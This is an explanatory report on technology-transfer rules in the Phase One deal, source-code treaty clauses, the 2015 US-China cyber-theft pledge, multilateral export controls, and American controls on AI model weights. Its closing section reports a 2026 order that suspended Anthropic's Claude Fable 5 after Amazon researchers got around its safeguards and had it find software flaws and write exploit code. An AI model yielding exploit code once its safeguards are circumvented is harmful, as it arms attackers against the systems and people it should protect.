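Article 1.5 may be the most useful provision for a victim because it can shift the burden of proof to the accused company. Suppose an engineer leaves a battery company for a rival, which soon uses materially the same process. Once the first company shows that the rival had the opportunity to get the secret and is using matching information, the rival has to show that it did not take the secret. Under the ordinary burden of proof, many of these cases would fail because victims can rarely see inside a competitor's factory.

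Most of the chapter's articles on trade secrets end with a statement that American law already provides equivalent treatment, so only China had to make changes, and it had already begun. Covington's *U.S.-China "Phase One" Trade Deal* (2020) judged the practical effect limited because a Chinese law of April 2019 had largely dealt with the same points, though the talks may have influenced that law. Covington also noted that the chapter does not expressly mention theft by Chinese state-backed hackers. Lawyers expected a second agreement to cover it, but the two governments never concluded one.

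Under Chapter 2 of the Phase One Agreement between the United States and China, neither government may require or pressure the other's companies, "formally or informally", to transfer technology in order to invest, obtain a licence, enter the market or receive a subsidy. According to USTR's *Phase One Agreement Technology Transfer Fact Sheet*, the ban also covers local governments, where American companies had often met the problem. Neither government may direct its companies to buy foreign technology in sectors that its industrial plans target and distort.

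These duties closely match the Section 301 findings, but the agreement does not define "pressure" or say when an industrial plan causes distortion. Article 2.3 protects technical information only if it is "not necessary" to show compliance with a regulation, and the regulator decides what the regulation requires. The duties also bind the United States. China could argue, for example, that the 2024 US law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban pressured the company to give up technology.

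### A dispute procedure without a judge

Chapter 7 of Phase One sets out how a complaint proceeds:

1. The complaining government sends a confidential appeal to an office of the other government, which has ten working days to assess it.
2. Officials have 21 days from receipt to settle the matter. If they fail, a deputy US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice minister have until day 45.
3. The complainant can then take the matter to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier, who must meet within 30 days of its request.
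4. If they also fail, the governments discuss a response to the damage. Without agreement, the complainant may suspend one of its own obligations or take another proportionate measure that it "considers appropriate".

If the accused government thinks the complainant acted in good faith, it may not retaliate or challenge the measure. If it thinks the complainant acted in bad faith, its only remedy is to leave the agreement.

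The procedure is much faster than a WTO case and can reach the last step in about two and a half months. The appeal need not name the company, which lowers the risk that officials will punish it for complaining. But the complainant, rather than an independent person, establishes the facts and decides whether a penalty is proportionate. The accused government must accept the result or give up the whole agreement. This suits a country with strong economic leverage, but a smaller state would gain little by copying it.

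### Compliance and the review of 2025

The clearest shortfall is in China's purchases of American goods and services, not in technology. China had promised to buy more than $535 billion worth of certain goods and services in 2020 and 2021, and USTR puts the shortfall at more than $217 billion.

China amended its trade secret laws. Miller Canfield, an American law firm, compared them with the agreement article by article and found, for instance, that the legislature had widened its definition of a trade secret to try to match the text. The legislature also removed the "great loss" threshold from the criminal code in December 2020. It is much harder to establish whether officials still pressure companies informally, and no public count of such cases exists.

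On 24 October 2025 USTR opened a new Section 301 investigation into whether China had carried out Phase One. USTR wrote in its notice that China "appears not to have lived up to" its commitments on intellectual property and forced technology transfer, among others. It gave figures only for the purchases and asked the public for concrete examples of the other alleged failures. Baker Botts (2025), another law firm, pointed out that the notice did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure. The United States has the final say under either route, but Section 301 lets it impose tariffs without first holding the talks in Chapter 7.

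USTR's *Section 301 Investigation* (2025) is the transcript of a public hearing on 16 December 2025. No determination appears to have followed by early December 2026. The November decisions in USTR (2026) concerned a separate matter, excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies. A finding against China would disturb other negotiations. According to Law360's *US, China Agree To Trade Truce Extension, Greer Says*, the United States and China agreed in September to extend their tariff truce while they discuss a broader deal.

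China's commerce ministry opened investigations in March 2026, partly into American bans on high-tech exports and limits on investment, according to Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026). The ministry suggested that some of these measures may break WTO rules or agreements between the two countries.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), some experts think Chinese negotiators pushed most of the American concerns about subsidies, technology transfer and theft into later talks. More tariffs may not bring those talks closer. *Section 301 Tariffs and China* (Kennedy and Reade, 2026) argues that USTR's new tariffs face legal hurdles, have missed their economic aims and make it harder for the United States to work with allies who share its complaints.

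### Treaty clauses on source code

The problem is worse for software. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Companies usually keep it secret and sell only a version that computers can run. A government that demands the source code before allowing a sale receives something a competitor could copy at once.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP forbids members from requiring the transfer of source code, or access to it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. A government may still order a company to change its code to comply with the law. The article has no express exception for regulators who want to read the code, so they would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary to protect health.

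Article 19.16 of the USMCA is broader, covering any software and the algorithms "expressed in that source code". It also gives regulators and courts more latitude to demand code, which they may do for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they guard it against unauthorised disclosure.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement that includes China, lists source code only as a subject for dialogue. A WTO rule could have gone further, and the United States had long supported one in talks on electronic commerce among some 90 members. It withdrew that support in October 2023, explaining that governments needed room to debate their own rules on data and source code. Business groups objected that the withdrawal left American companies exposed abroad, while its supporters feared that the clause would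 restrict competition and AI regulators. The text most participants agreed on in July 2024 has no source-code clause. The second Trump administration has again sought such protections in bilateral deals, such as its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia.

### Protecting AI code and inspecting it

Regulators have good reasons to look inside an AI system, because testing its answers may not reveal how the developer selected the training data or whether a safety filter runs in every version. The EU's AI Act therefore lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other tests or found them insufficient.

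An inspection of that kind would probably fit the USMCA exception, since it concerns one system and follows a reasoned request. A law requiring every developer to submit its code before release would be harder to defend, because the exception covers "specific" inquiries. Under the CPTPP, even the single inspection would need a general exception, unless the system fell outside the rule's limit to mass-market software.

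The clauses also fit AI poorly because much of a model's value lies in its weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The USMCA defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, which might cover the procedure for running a model but does not obviously cover billions of stored numbers. A government could therefore demand the weights and argue that it had not demanded source code.

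China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. A Chinese regulator can defend that as ordinary supervision, as a European one would, but a foreign developer may fear that the answers will reach a Chinese competitor. Confidentiality duties like those in Phase One help against a careless or corrupt official, but not if the government itself wants the technology. In that case, the developer is safer if inspectors test the model through an interface, or read the code on the company's premises without taking a copy.

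## The 2015 pledge not to steal by hacking for commercial gain

None of the trade agreements described so far expressly forbids a government from hacking a foreign company and passing the files to its own industry. On 25 September 2015, the American and Chinese presidents, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, announced in Washington that neither government would do this. The pledge is a political commitment, not a treaty. Several other governments soon obtained similar promises from China, and the pledge is still the closest thing to an agreed rule against commercial espionage by states.

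### From the 2014 indictment to the summit

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of thefts from companies to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Obama prepared to raise the thefts with Xi at a summit in California that June. Edward Snowden's first leaks about American surveillance appeared at about the same time and weakened the American position, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, the security company that later bought Mandiant. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that Snowden had exposed American "hypocrisy and arrogance".

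On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five officers of Unit 61398 with hacking six American organisations in nuclear power, metals and solar energy. The attorney general called these the first charges against a state actor for this kind of hacking, as Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues (2015), in *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, record. The officers were in China, out of reach of American courts. China responded by suspending a working group on cyber issues that the two governments had set up at the California summit, according to McConnell, in *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*

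In April 2015 Obama added a financial threat by signing an executive order that let the Treasury freeze the American assets of people and companies responsible for stealing trade secrets by hacking. By August, newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. On 16 September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Obama called the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop". In a speech in Seattle three days before the announcement, Xi promised that his government would not engage in commercial theft "in whatever form".

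Newspapers reported that China had arrested a handful of hackers at American request. According to Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015*, the US government never confirmed the reports, and outside experts thought the people arrested had supplied the army with malicious software but were not officers. Segal also asked whether China had made a real concession or a tactical one to keep sanctions from spoiling the visit.

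### What the sentence covers and leaves out

The two governments each published their own summary of the visit instead of signing a joint document. The key sentence is the same in the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) and in the English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The promise covers trade secrets and "confidential business information", but it prohibits only theft intended to give companies or whole industries "competitive advantages".

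The pledge binds only governments, so criminals who steal a design and sell it to a manufacturer do not breach it if no official is involved. Obama recounted in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) that Xi had said he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. The wording does not limit who the victims may be, so a government's theft from a German company would seem to break the pledge as much as a theft from an American one.

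"Knowingly support" would cover a ministry that pays hackers or gives them tools for a theft it knows about. It does not clearly cover a ministry that tolerates hackers, or that buys files from a contractor without asking where they came from. Chinese hacking groups include contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as officials, so this gap is large. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to run operations it could more plausibly deny.

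The pledge covers only "cyber-enabled theft", which leaves out most older methods. It does not apply if an intelligence officer recruits an engineer who carries drawings out of a factory on paper, although it would apply if the same drawings were hacked from a server. A companion White House *FACT SHEET* (2015) on economic relations has a broader sentence, which China's list repeats, covering "misappropriation of intellectual property" by any means. However, both countries only "affirm that states should not" do it, which is weaker than agreeing that they will not. Neither document defines theft, so it is unclear whether training an AI model on a rival's outputs would count.

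The description of what may not be stolen is much wider, since "confidential business information" covers bid prices, negotiating plans and legal advice as well as designs. American prosecutors alleged in the 2014 indictment that the officers took cost data and lawyers' correspondence from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, while it was pursuing a trade case against Chinese competitors. Such files would help a rival even though they contain no technology.

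The last phrase, on intent, excludes spying for national security. The pledge would not have covered the theft of 22 million people's personal data from the US Office of Personnel Management, which American officials had blamed on Chinese hackers in the months before the summit. The administration treated that theft as ordinary espionage, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed grudging admiration for it.

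Thefts are harder to classify when the same file has both military and commercial uses. FireEye found Chinese groups collecting data on navigation software, which could guide a missile or a delivery van, and concluded that outsiders often cannot classify such a theft without seeing who ends up using the data. Burke (2021) points out in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* that the presidents never explained where they saw the dividing line. At the news conference, Xi did not mention purpose, promising only that neither government would support "online theft of intellectual properties".

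Both governments already denied stealing for commercial gain, so neither had to admit anything or announce a change of policy. McConnell thought that without work on compliance the promise would be "merely window dressing". Kohne, Kho and Turetsky (2015), in *China-U.S. Agreement on Cyber-Theft for Commercial Gain*, saw more value in it for the United States, because China had until then resisted distinguishing hacking to help companies from ordinary espionage.

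### The hotline and the ministerial dialogue

Each government also promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with a hacking case. If an American company traced an intrusion to a server in Shanghai, for example, US officials could ask China to collect evidence from the server and stop the attack. China would act within its own laws and report back.

Ministers were to meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered such requests, and officials could escalate problems through a hotline. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security would lead the American side. The Chinese side would include the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, which Western governments later accused of running one of the largest campaigns of commercial theft. A separate group of senior experts would discuss international norms.

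These arrangements suited ordinary cybercrime, which both governments wanted to stop. They were less useful against state hacking, because the victim's government had to send its request to the government it suspected. The ministers reviewed the answers to requests, but no one had the power to inspect, rule on whether a theft had occurred, or impose a penalty.

According to Segal, officials at the first meeting, in December 2015, agreed on guidelines for requests, planned joint exercises for the spring and began to define how the hotline would work. The Trump administration folded the talks into a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017. The talks then lapsed. Mitchell (2018) reported in *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* that by July 2018, Chinese officials were telling an American visitor that Washington had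 shown interest in restarting them.

### The G20 text and the bilateral copies

Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October 2015, when Xi visited London. Germany followed in June 2016, Australia in April 2017 and Canada in June 2017. These deals also provided no inspectors or penalties, but each government could now cite a commitment China had made directly to it.

The widest version came from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. In November 2015, its leaders met in Antalya, Turkey, and affirmed in their communiqué (G20, 2015) that no country should conduct or support such theft. Obama said the United States had drafted the G20's cyber norms, according to the Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage*. The G20 sentence, which Lawfare reproduced, differs slightly from the bilateral one. It omits "knowingly", which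 makes it harder for a government to plead ignorance, but it uses "should" rather than "will".

Burke thinks the G20 deal depended on the bilateral one, because a rule without China would have left out the country that, by some estimates, was behind more than half of all state-sponsored economic espionage. The G20 has done little with the rule since. Indonesia, India and Brazil each left the subject off the agenda when they chaired the group, according to Priyandita and Hogeveen (2025) in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) that the US State Department funded. They found that no emerging economy's government had spoken up about the hacking of innovative firms, although such firms in Asia and Latin America are increasingly among the victims.

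### Why the UN norms do not contain the rule

The UN's norms for state behaviour in cyberspace do not contain the ban on commercial theft, though people often mention them together with the G20 text. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms, such as not damaging other states' critical infrastructure and helping when another state is under attack. A second expert group explained these norms in more detail in 2021. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed them in its final report and did not add a ban on stealing business secrets.

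The norm among the eleven that comes closest to covering commercial theft says that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by computer. The Strategist's *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, an article on ASPI's website, relies on this norm to argue that governments must act against thieves on their soil. The argument works only if the theft is an internationally wrongful act, and many lawyers think that commercial espionage by itself is not. A state accusing another of breaking an agreed norm on commercial theft therefore has to cite the G20 commitment or a bilateral one.

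### What the intrusion counts show

FireEye made the best-known attempt to test the pledge. Its analysts reviewed 72 groups that they believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests, and counted the networks these groups had broken into since early 2013. They counted an intrusion only if the hackers had entered a network from outside. Their total was 262, of which 182 affected American organisations and 80 organisations elsewhere.

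FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reported that active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story, reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping the pledge.

FireEye itself was more careful about what caused the decline. Its chart shows activity starting to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dropped further in the weeks before Xi's visit, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye called the agreement "one point amongst dramatic changes" that had been under way for years.

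The count is also a weak test of compliance. FireEye counted only the intrusions that its own products and investigators detected, mostly at its customers. Companies often discover intruders months after they enter, so the figures for early 2016 were probably incomplete. The count covered every kind of intrusion, but the pledge forbids only theft for commercial advantage, so a fall in spying on defence ministries would have lowered the count even if commercial theft had continued unchanged.

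Hacking of companies continued after the pledge, and by June 2016 FireEye had seen 13 Chinese groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In April and May 2016, three of these groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye did not see any data being taken. By March 2016, another group had gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company, probably to copy them out of the network. None of these cases proves that the pledge was broken, because FireEye could not show who had ordered the intrusions or who would have received the files.

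By 2018 experts disagreed about whether the evidence showed that China had broken the pledge. USTR concluded in its Section 301 report that Chinese state hacking of American companies had continued, and the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) also treated China as a persistent threat. *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018), a news story about that assessment, reported that the thefts went on "at lower volumes" than before the pledge. But Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, told Mitchell that USTR had not clearly shown a violation. The only specific case USTR cited from after 2015 was the indictment of a Chinese technology company, and Painter wanted to know whether the state had directed the company. James Lewis of CSIS told Mitchell that "most people" thought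 the deal was holding.

In September 2018, ASPI and researchers in the United States and Germany found China clearly or probably in breach of each of its promises to the United States, Germany and Australia, according to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018). The evidence in that summary is uneven. It cites a survey in which 53% of German companies reported being affected by cyber espionage, but that figure is not specific to China. Its largest Australian example, an attack said to have cost the mining company Rio Tinto £800 million, became public in 2012, five years before Australia's deal.

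ASPI's later studies rely on a list of publicly reported state-sponsored cyber operations kept by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Strategist counted about 40 reports of state-sponsored cyber espionage from 2014 to 2016 and hundreds afterwards. It describes a temporary dip after the G20 agreement, then a tripling between 2017 and 2022. Priyandita and Hogeveen write that cyber theft of intellectual property quadrupled between 2015 and 2023.

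These numbers can't be combined with FireEye's into one trend, because FireEye counted break-ins by Chinese groups that it detected itself, while ASPI used public reports about hackers from any country. The Strategist acknowledges that not all the cases were economic espionage. After 2015, governments and security companies also became much more willing to publish what they found, which would raise the count even if hacking stayed level. However, many thefts never become public. ASPI's numbers are good evidence that the pledge did not end state hacking of companies, but they don't reliably show how much of that hacking breaks the pledge.

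### The APT10 indictment of December 2018

The clearest accusation of a breach concerned APT10, the name security companies gave to a Chinese hacking group. On 20 December 2018, the US Department of Justice published charges against two alleged members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. According to the indictment, they worked for a company in Tianjin and acted in association with the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, in a campaign that ran from 2006 to 2018.

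From at least 2014, the group attacked managed service providers, companies that run other companies' computer systems. Providers need access to their clients' networks, so intruders who break into a provider can use that access to reach its clients. In *Joint Statement* (2018), Pompeo and Nielsen, the American secretaries of state and homeland security, wrote that the group had reached companies in at least 12 countries this way. Prosecutors alleged that the group had stolen data from 45 American technology companies and government agencies across its campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Justice Department indicts two Chinese nationals over global hacking campaign* (2018).

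Allied governments coordinated their statements but used different words about the pledge. Pompeo and Nielsen were "concerned" that the activity violated China's 2015 commitments. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* went further, accusing "elements of the Chinese government" of not upholding the bilateral deal and calling the campaign inconsistent with the G20 text. The Australian Government's *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018) also blamed the Ministry of State Security. Japan reported continuous APT10 attacks on its companies and universities, according to Security Boulevard's *‘Five Eyes’ Countries Attribute APT10 Attacks to Chinese Intelligence Service* (2018).

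City A.M.'s *China rebuffs accusations of major cyber hacks on UK and US* reported that China called the accusations slanderous and asked the United States to withdraw the charges. The United States held off on sanctions, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Charges Members of China’s Elite APT10 with Hacking* (2018).

The case tied the hackers to a named state agency and alleged that they were still at work years after the pledge, two points that earlier accusations had left open. It is weaker on intent, because none of the charges (conspiracy to commit computer intrusion, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft) requires proof that a Chinese company received the files. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Two hackers affiliated to Chinese state-backed APT10 accused of breaching U.S. military* reports that the group also took data on more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, so it was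 also doing the kind of spying that the pledge allows. But the hackers entered companies in many industries and countries, and military interest alone seems an unlikely reason for such a range of targets.

### Why the hacking fell and then returned

American pressure explains part of the timing. The decline in FireEye's data began soon after the May 2014 indictment, and NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* placed the sharpest drop in the summer of 2015, when the sanctions threat was growing. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, credited the indictment and embarrassment over the 2013 report, which his own company had written. The sanctions threat cannot have started the decline, because Obama did not sign the order until April 2015.

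Changes inside China could have produced much the same decline. Segal, who wrote the American part of ASPI's 2018 study, pointed out that army hackers had been using government equipment after hours to steal for private profit, and that Xi's campaign against corruption made this dangerous. Xi also reorganised the army and moved its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, meant to concentrate on military tasks. But China created that force only at the end of December 2015, after most of the decline. The anti-corruption campaign began early enough to have contributed from the start.

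Some of the decline may also reflect hackers becoming harder to detect. Segal cites unnamed officials who said the 2014 indictment shifted much of the work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled. APT10 was already breaking into service providers when FireEye published its figures, but the main public report on that campaign came out in 2017. Recorded Future's *Charting China’s Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) describes later Chinese groups as stealthier still, routing attacks through networks that hide their origin and using software already on the victim's computers, which leaves fewer traces. In *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, Segal argued that analysts should therefore measure the economic damage rather than the number of attacks.

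These explanations are compatible. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms together pushed the army out of much of its commercial hacking, while the Ministry of State Security continued with fewer, better hidden operations. That would mean the pledge and the pressure behind it did more to change who stole and how than to stop the theft. It is unknown how much less was stolen in the meantime.

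ASPI's 2018 study suggested that the hacking returned because China had reduced Western frustration to a level that governments would tolerate, and that China would not change course unless those governments imposed stronger consequences. Burke suggests that Xi may instead have seen the deal as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Obama left office.

Chinese officials may also sincerely regard much of the theft as security work. Many advanced technologies have both civilian and military uses, and Burke notes that the first Trump administration also began to treat economic security as part of national security. China's 2017 intelligence law further blurs the line between commerce and security by obliging Chinese companies to help the intelligence services.

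### The pledge's standing today

Neither government appears to have formally withdrawn the pledge. China still denies that it steals for commercial gain and says it opposes all hacking. American officials say China has broken the pledge, but as of mid-2018 they had not publicly used the agreement's channels to notify China of a violation. The Phase One trade agreement of 2020 did not replace the pledge, since it did not cover theft by state-backed hackers.

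The pledge is still useful to governments that want to accuse China publicly. When Britain did so in 2018, it could point to China's own promise and did not have to argue that espionage is illegal. The accusation hurt China's reputation somewhat but did not visibly change its behaviour.

The Strategist has urged the G20 to reaffirm its 2015 commitment and write guidance on how to apply it. Reaffirming it should be easy, because every member can keep denying that it steals for its companies. Agreeing on guidance would be much harder, because it would have to specify when stealing a dual-use design counts as commercial, and governments that spy on foreign companies for security reasons benefit from leaving that vague.

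## Export controls that states agree on together

Unlike the 2015 pledge, which was meant to restrain governments that take technology, export controls apply to the companies that own it. These companies need a licence before they can send listed goods, software or know-how to foreign recipients. One country's controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same product from another country, so states that make similar products have tried to restrict their export together.

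### From a proposal to a licence

Diplomats call a group of states that coordinates its controls a multilateral export control regime. The main one for dual-use technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 and has its secretariat in Vienna. A new entry on its list goes through four stages:

1. A member proposes an item, such as a machine tool that cuts more precisely than a stated limit.
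2. Technical experts from the member states argue over the wording and the limit. A strict limit would burden ordinary trade, while a loose one would let useful military equipment through.
3. The members' annual meeting, usually in December, adopts the entry if nobody objects.
4. Each government writes it into national law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this. The EU keeps a common list, but its member states issue the licences.

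Each government then decides licence applications for itself. Members tell one another about some of the sales they refuse, but another member may still approve the same sale.

### CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), gave its members much more power over each other's sales. The United States and its European allies set it up in 1949 to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. It eventually had 17 members, including Japan. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale. But CoCom had no founding treaty, inspectors or penalties, and it depended on national officials to check what exporters told them.

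In the early 1980s, Japanese officials failed to stop a sale that CoCom rules prohibited. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, sold a Leningrad shipyard four large milling machines that could shape smoother, quieter propellers, making submarines harder to track. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. To get around these rules, Toshiba Machine described the equipment in its licence application as a simpler model.

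An employee of the Japanese trading company that had helped arrange the sale reported the scheme to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. They reopened the matter only after American officials pressed the Japanese and Norwegian governments with further evidence, and Japanese police made arrests in 1987.

The Japanese penalties were light. The time limit for prosecuting the main sale had passed, so prosecutors relied on later shipments of parts and software. In 1988 a court gave two employees suspended sentences and fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000. Japan barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. The US Congress imposed much harsher penalties, banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barring their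 parent companies from most US government contracts for the same period.

Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, whose submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. Each member's power to veto exports had therefore not prevented repeated breaches. The heaviest punishment came from the United States, the member whose market mattered most to the companies.

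### Wassenaar and Russia's seat

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, is looser. It is not aimed at any particular country, and members cannot veto individual sales. It is a political commitment among 42 members, including the United States, most EU countries, Japan, India and Russia, but not China.

Every change to the list needs consensus, so Russia can block controls meant partly to keep technology from its own army. Western officials say it has blocked many proposals since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The existing list remains in use but is falling behind in fast-moving fields such as chips and quantum computing.

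Smaller groups have begun to coordinate outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and both introduced national controls that year without naming China. The three governments never published the agreement. In 2024 several countries, including Britain, France, Canada and the United States, placed similar controls on quantum computers. The EU followed in 2025 by adding items to its control list that Wassenaar members had not been able to adopt. Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, deals with some of the same issues.

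A small group can act quickly and leave out countries likely to obstruct it. But its controls fail if a country outside the group makes a substitute, and its members may disagree about how much trade to give up. Dutch and Japanese companies, for example, earn a great deal by selling chipmaking machines to China.

Some members of the US Congress want to press allies harder. By May 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The bill is meant to align allied controls on essential chipmaking equipment with American ones. The United States already has strong leverage because it claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. When it extended that claim to more chipmaking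 equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Withdrawing such exemptions might close gaps faster than negotiation, but it would give Dutch and Japanese firms a reason to remove American parts from their machines.

### Emailed designs, foreign staff and cloud access

Export controls cover "technology" as well as goods because a design file can be sent abroad in seconds without going through customs, and its owner still has the original. The machines sold to Leningrad, by contrast, had to travel by ship, and Toshiba Machine's engineers had to install them. "Technology" here means the specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. Emailing a controlled drawing abroad counts as an export, and explaining it over the telephone can too.

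American law goes further and also covers technology shared inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. Companies therefore have to check their employees' citizenship and residency status and restrict what some of them may see. The government learns of most breaches only if someone reports them.

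Export controls generally do not apply to information that is already public. This makes software hard to control, as an early dispute over encryption showed. In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released the encryption program PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, supporters had PGP's source code printed as a book, which could legally leave the country, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

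Cloud computing raised a different problem because a customer can use a machine or program without receiving it. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its export rules. The agency took a similar view of software on American servers if foreign users could not download it or receive its code, the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in a third country.

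A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to BIS (2026), it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on shipping chips. The rule regulates the chips but not the rental service itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

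The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that the chips will end up in China. None of the five countries belongs to Wassenaar. The rule exempts some American-owned buyers.

### How model weights entered and left the American list

Model weights are as easy to copy as any other file. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the control list, although no regime had agreed on such an entry. The entry covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS regarded the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's ability, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A developer can calculate that number before testing the model. But training methods improve, so a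 later model could match a controlled one with less computation and fall below the threshold.

The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a licence requirement cannot recall a published file. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little when anyone could download a better model. The rule's scope would therefore have narrowed as open models, including Chinese ones, improved. The rule's text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, also covered some weights produced abroad, using a version of the claim to control foreign-made products that Washington applies to chipmaking equipment.

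The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The US Government Accountability Office found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect while officials acted as if it no longer existed. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights.

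The American export control list currently has no entry specifically for model weights. Companies may still need a licence to send them to certain military users or blacklisted firms, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send an individual company a letter requiring it to get a licence.

### The American order against Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department sent such a letter on 12 June 2026 to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the United States has used export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable available).

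Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

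The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do the same. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026), but he did not describe that evaluation.

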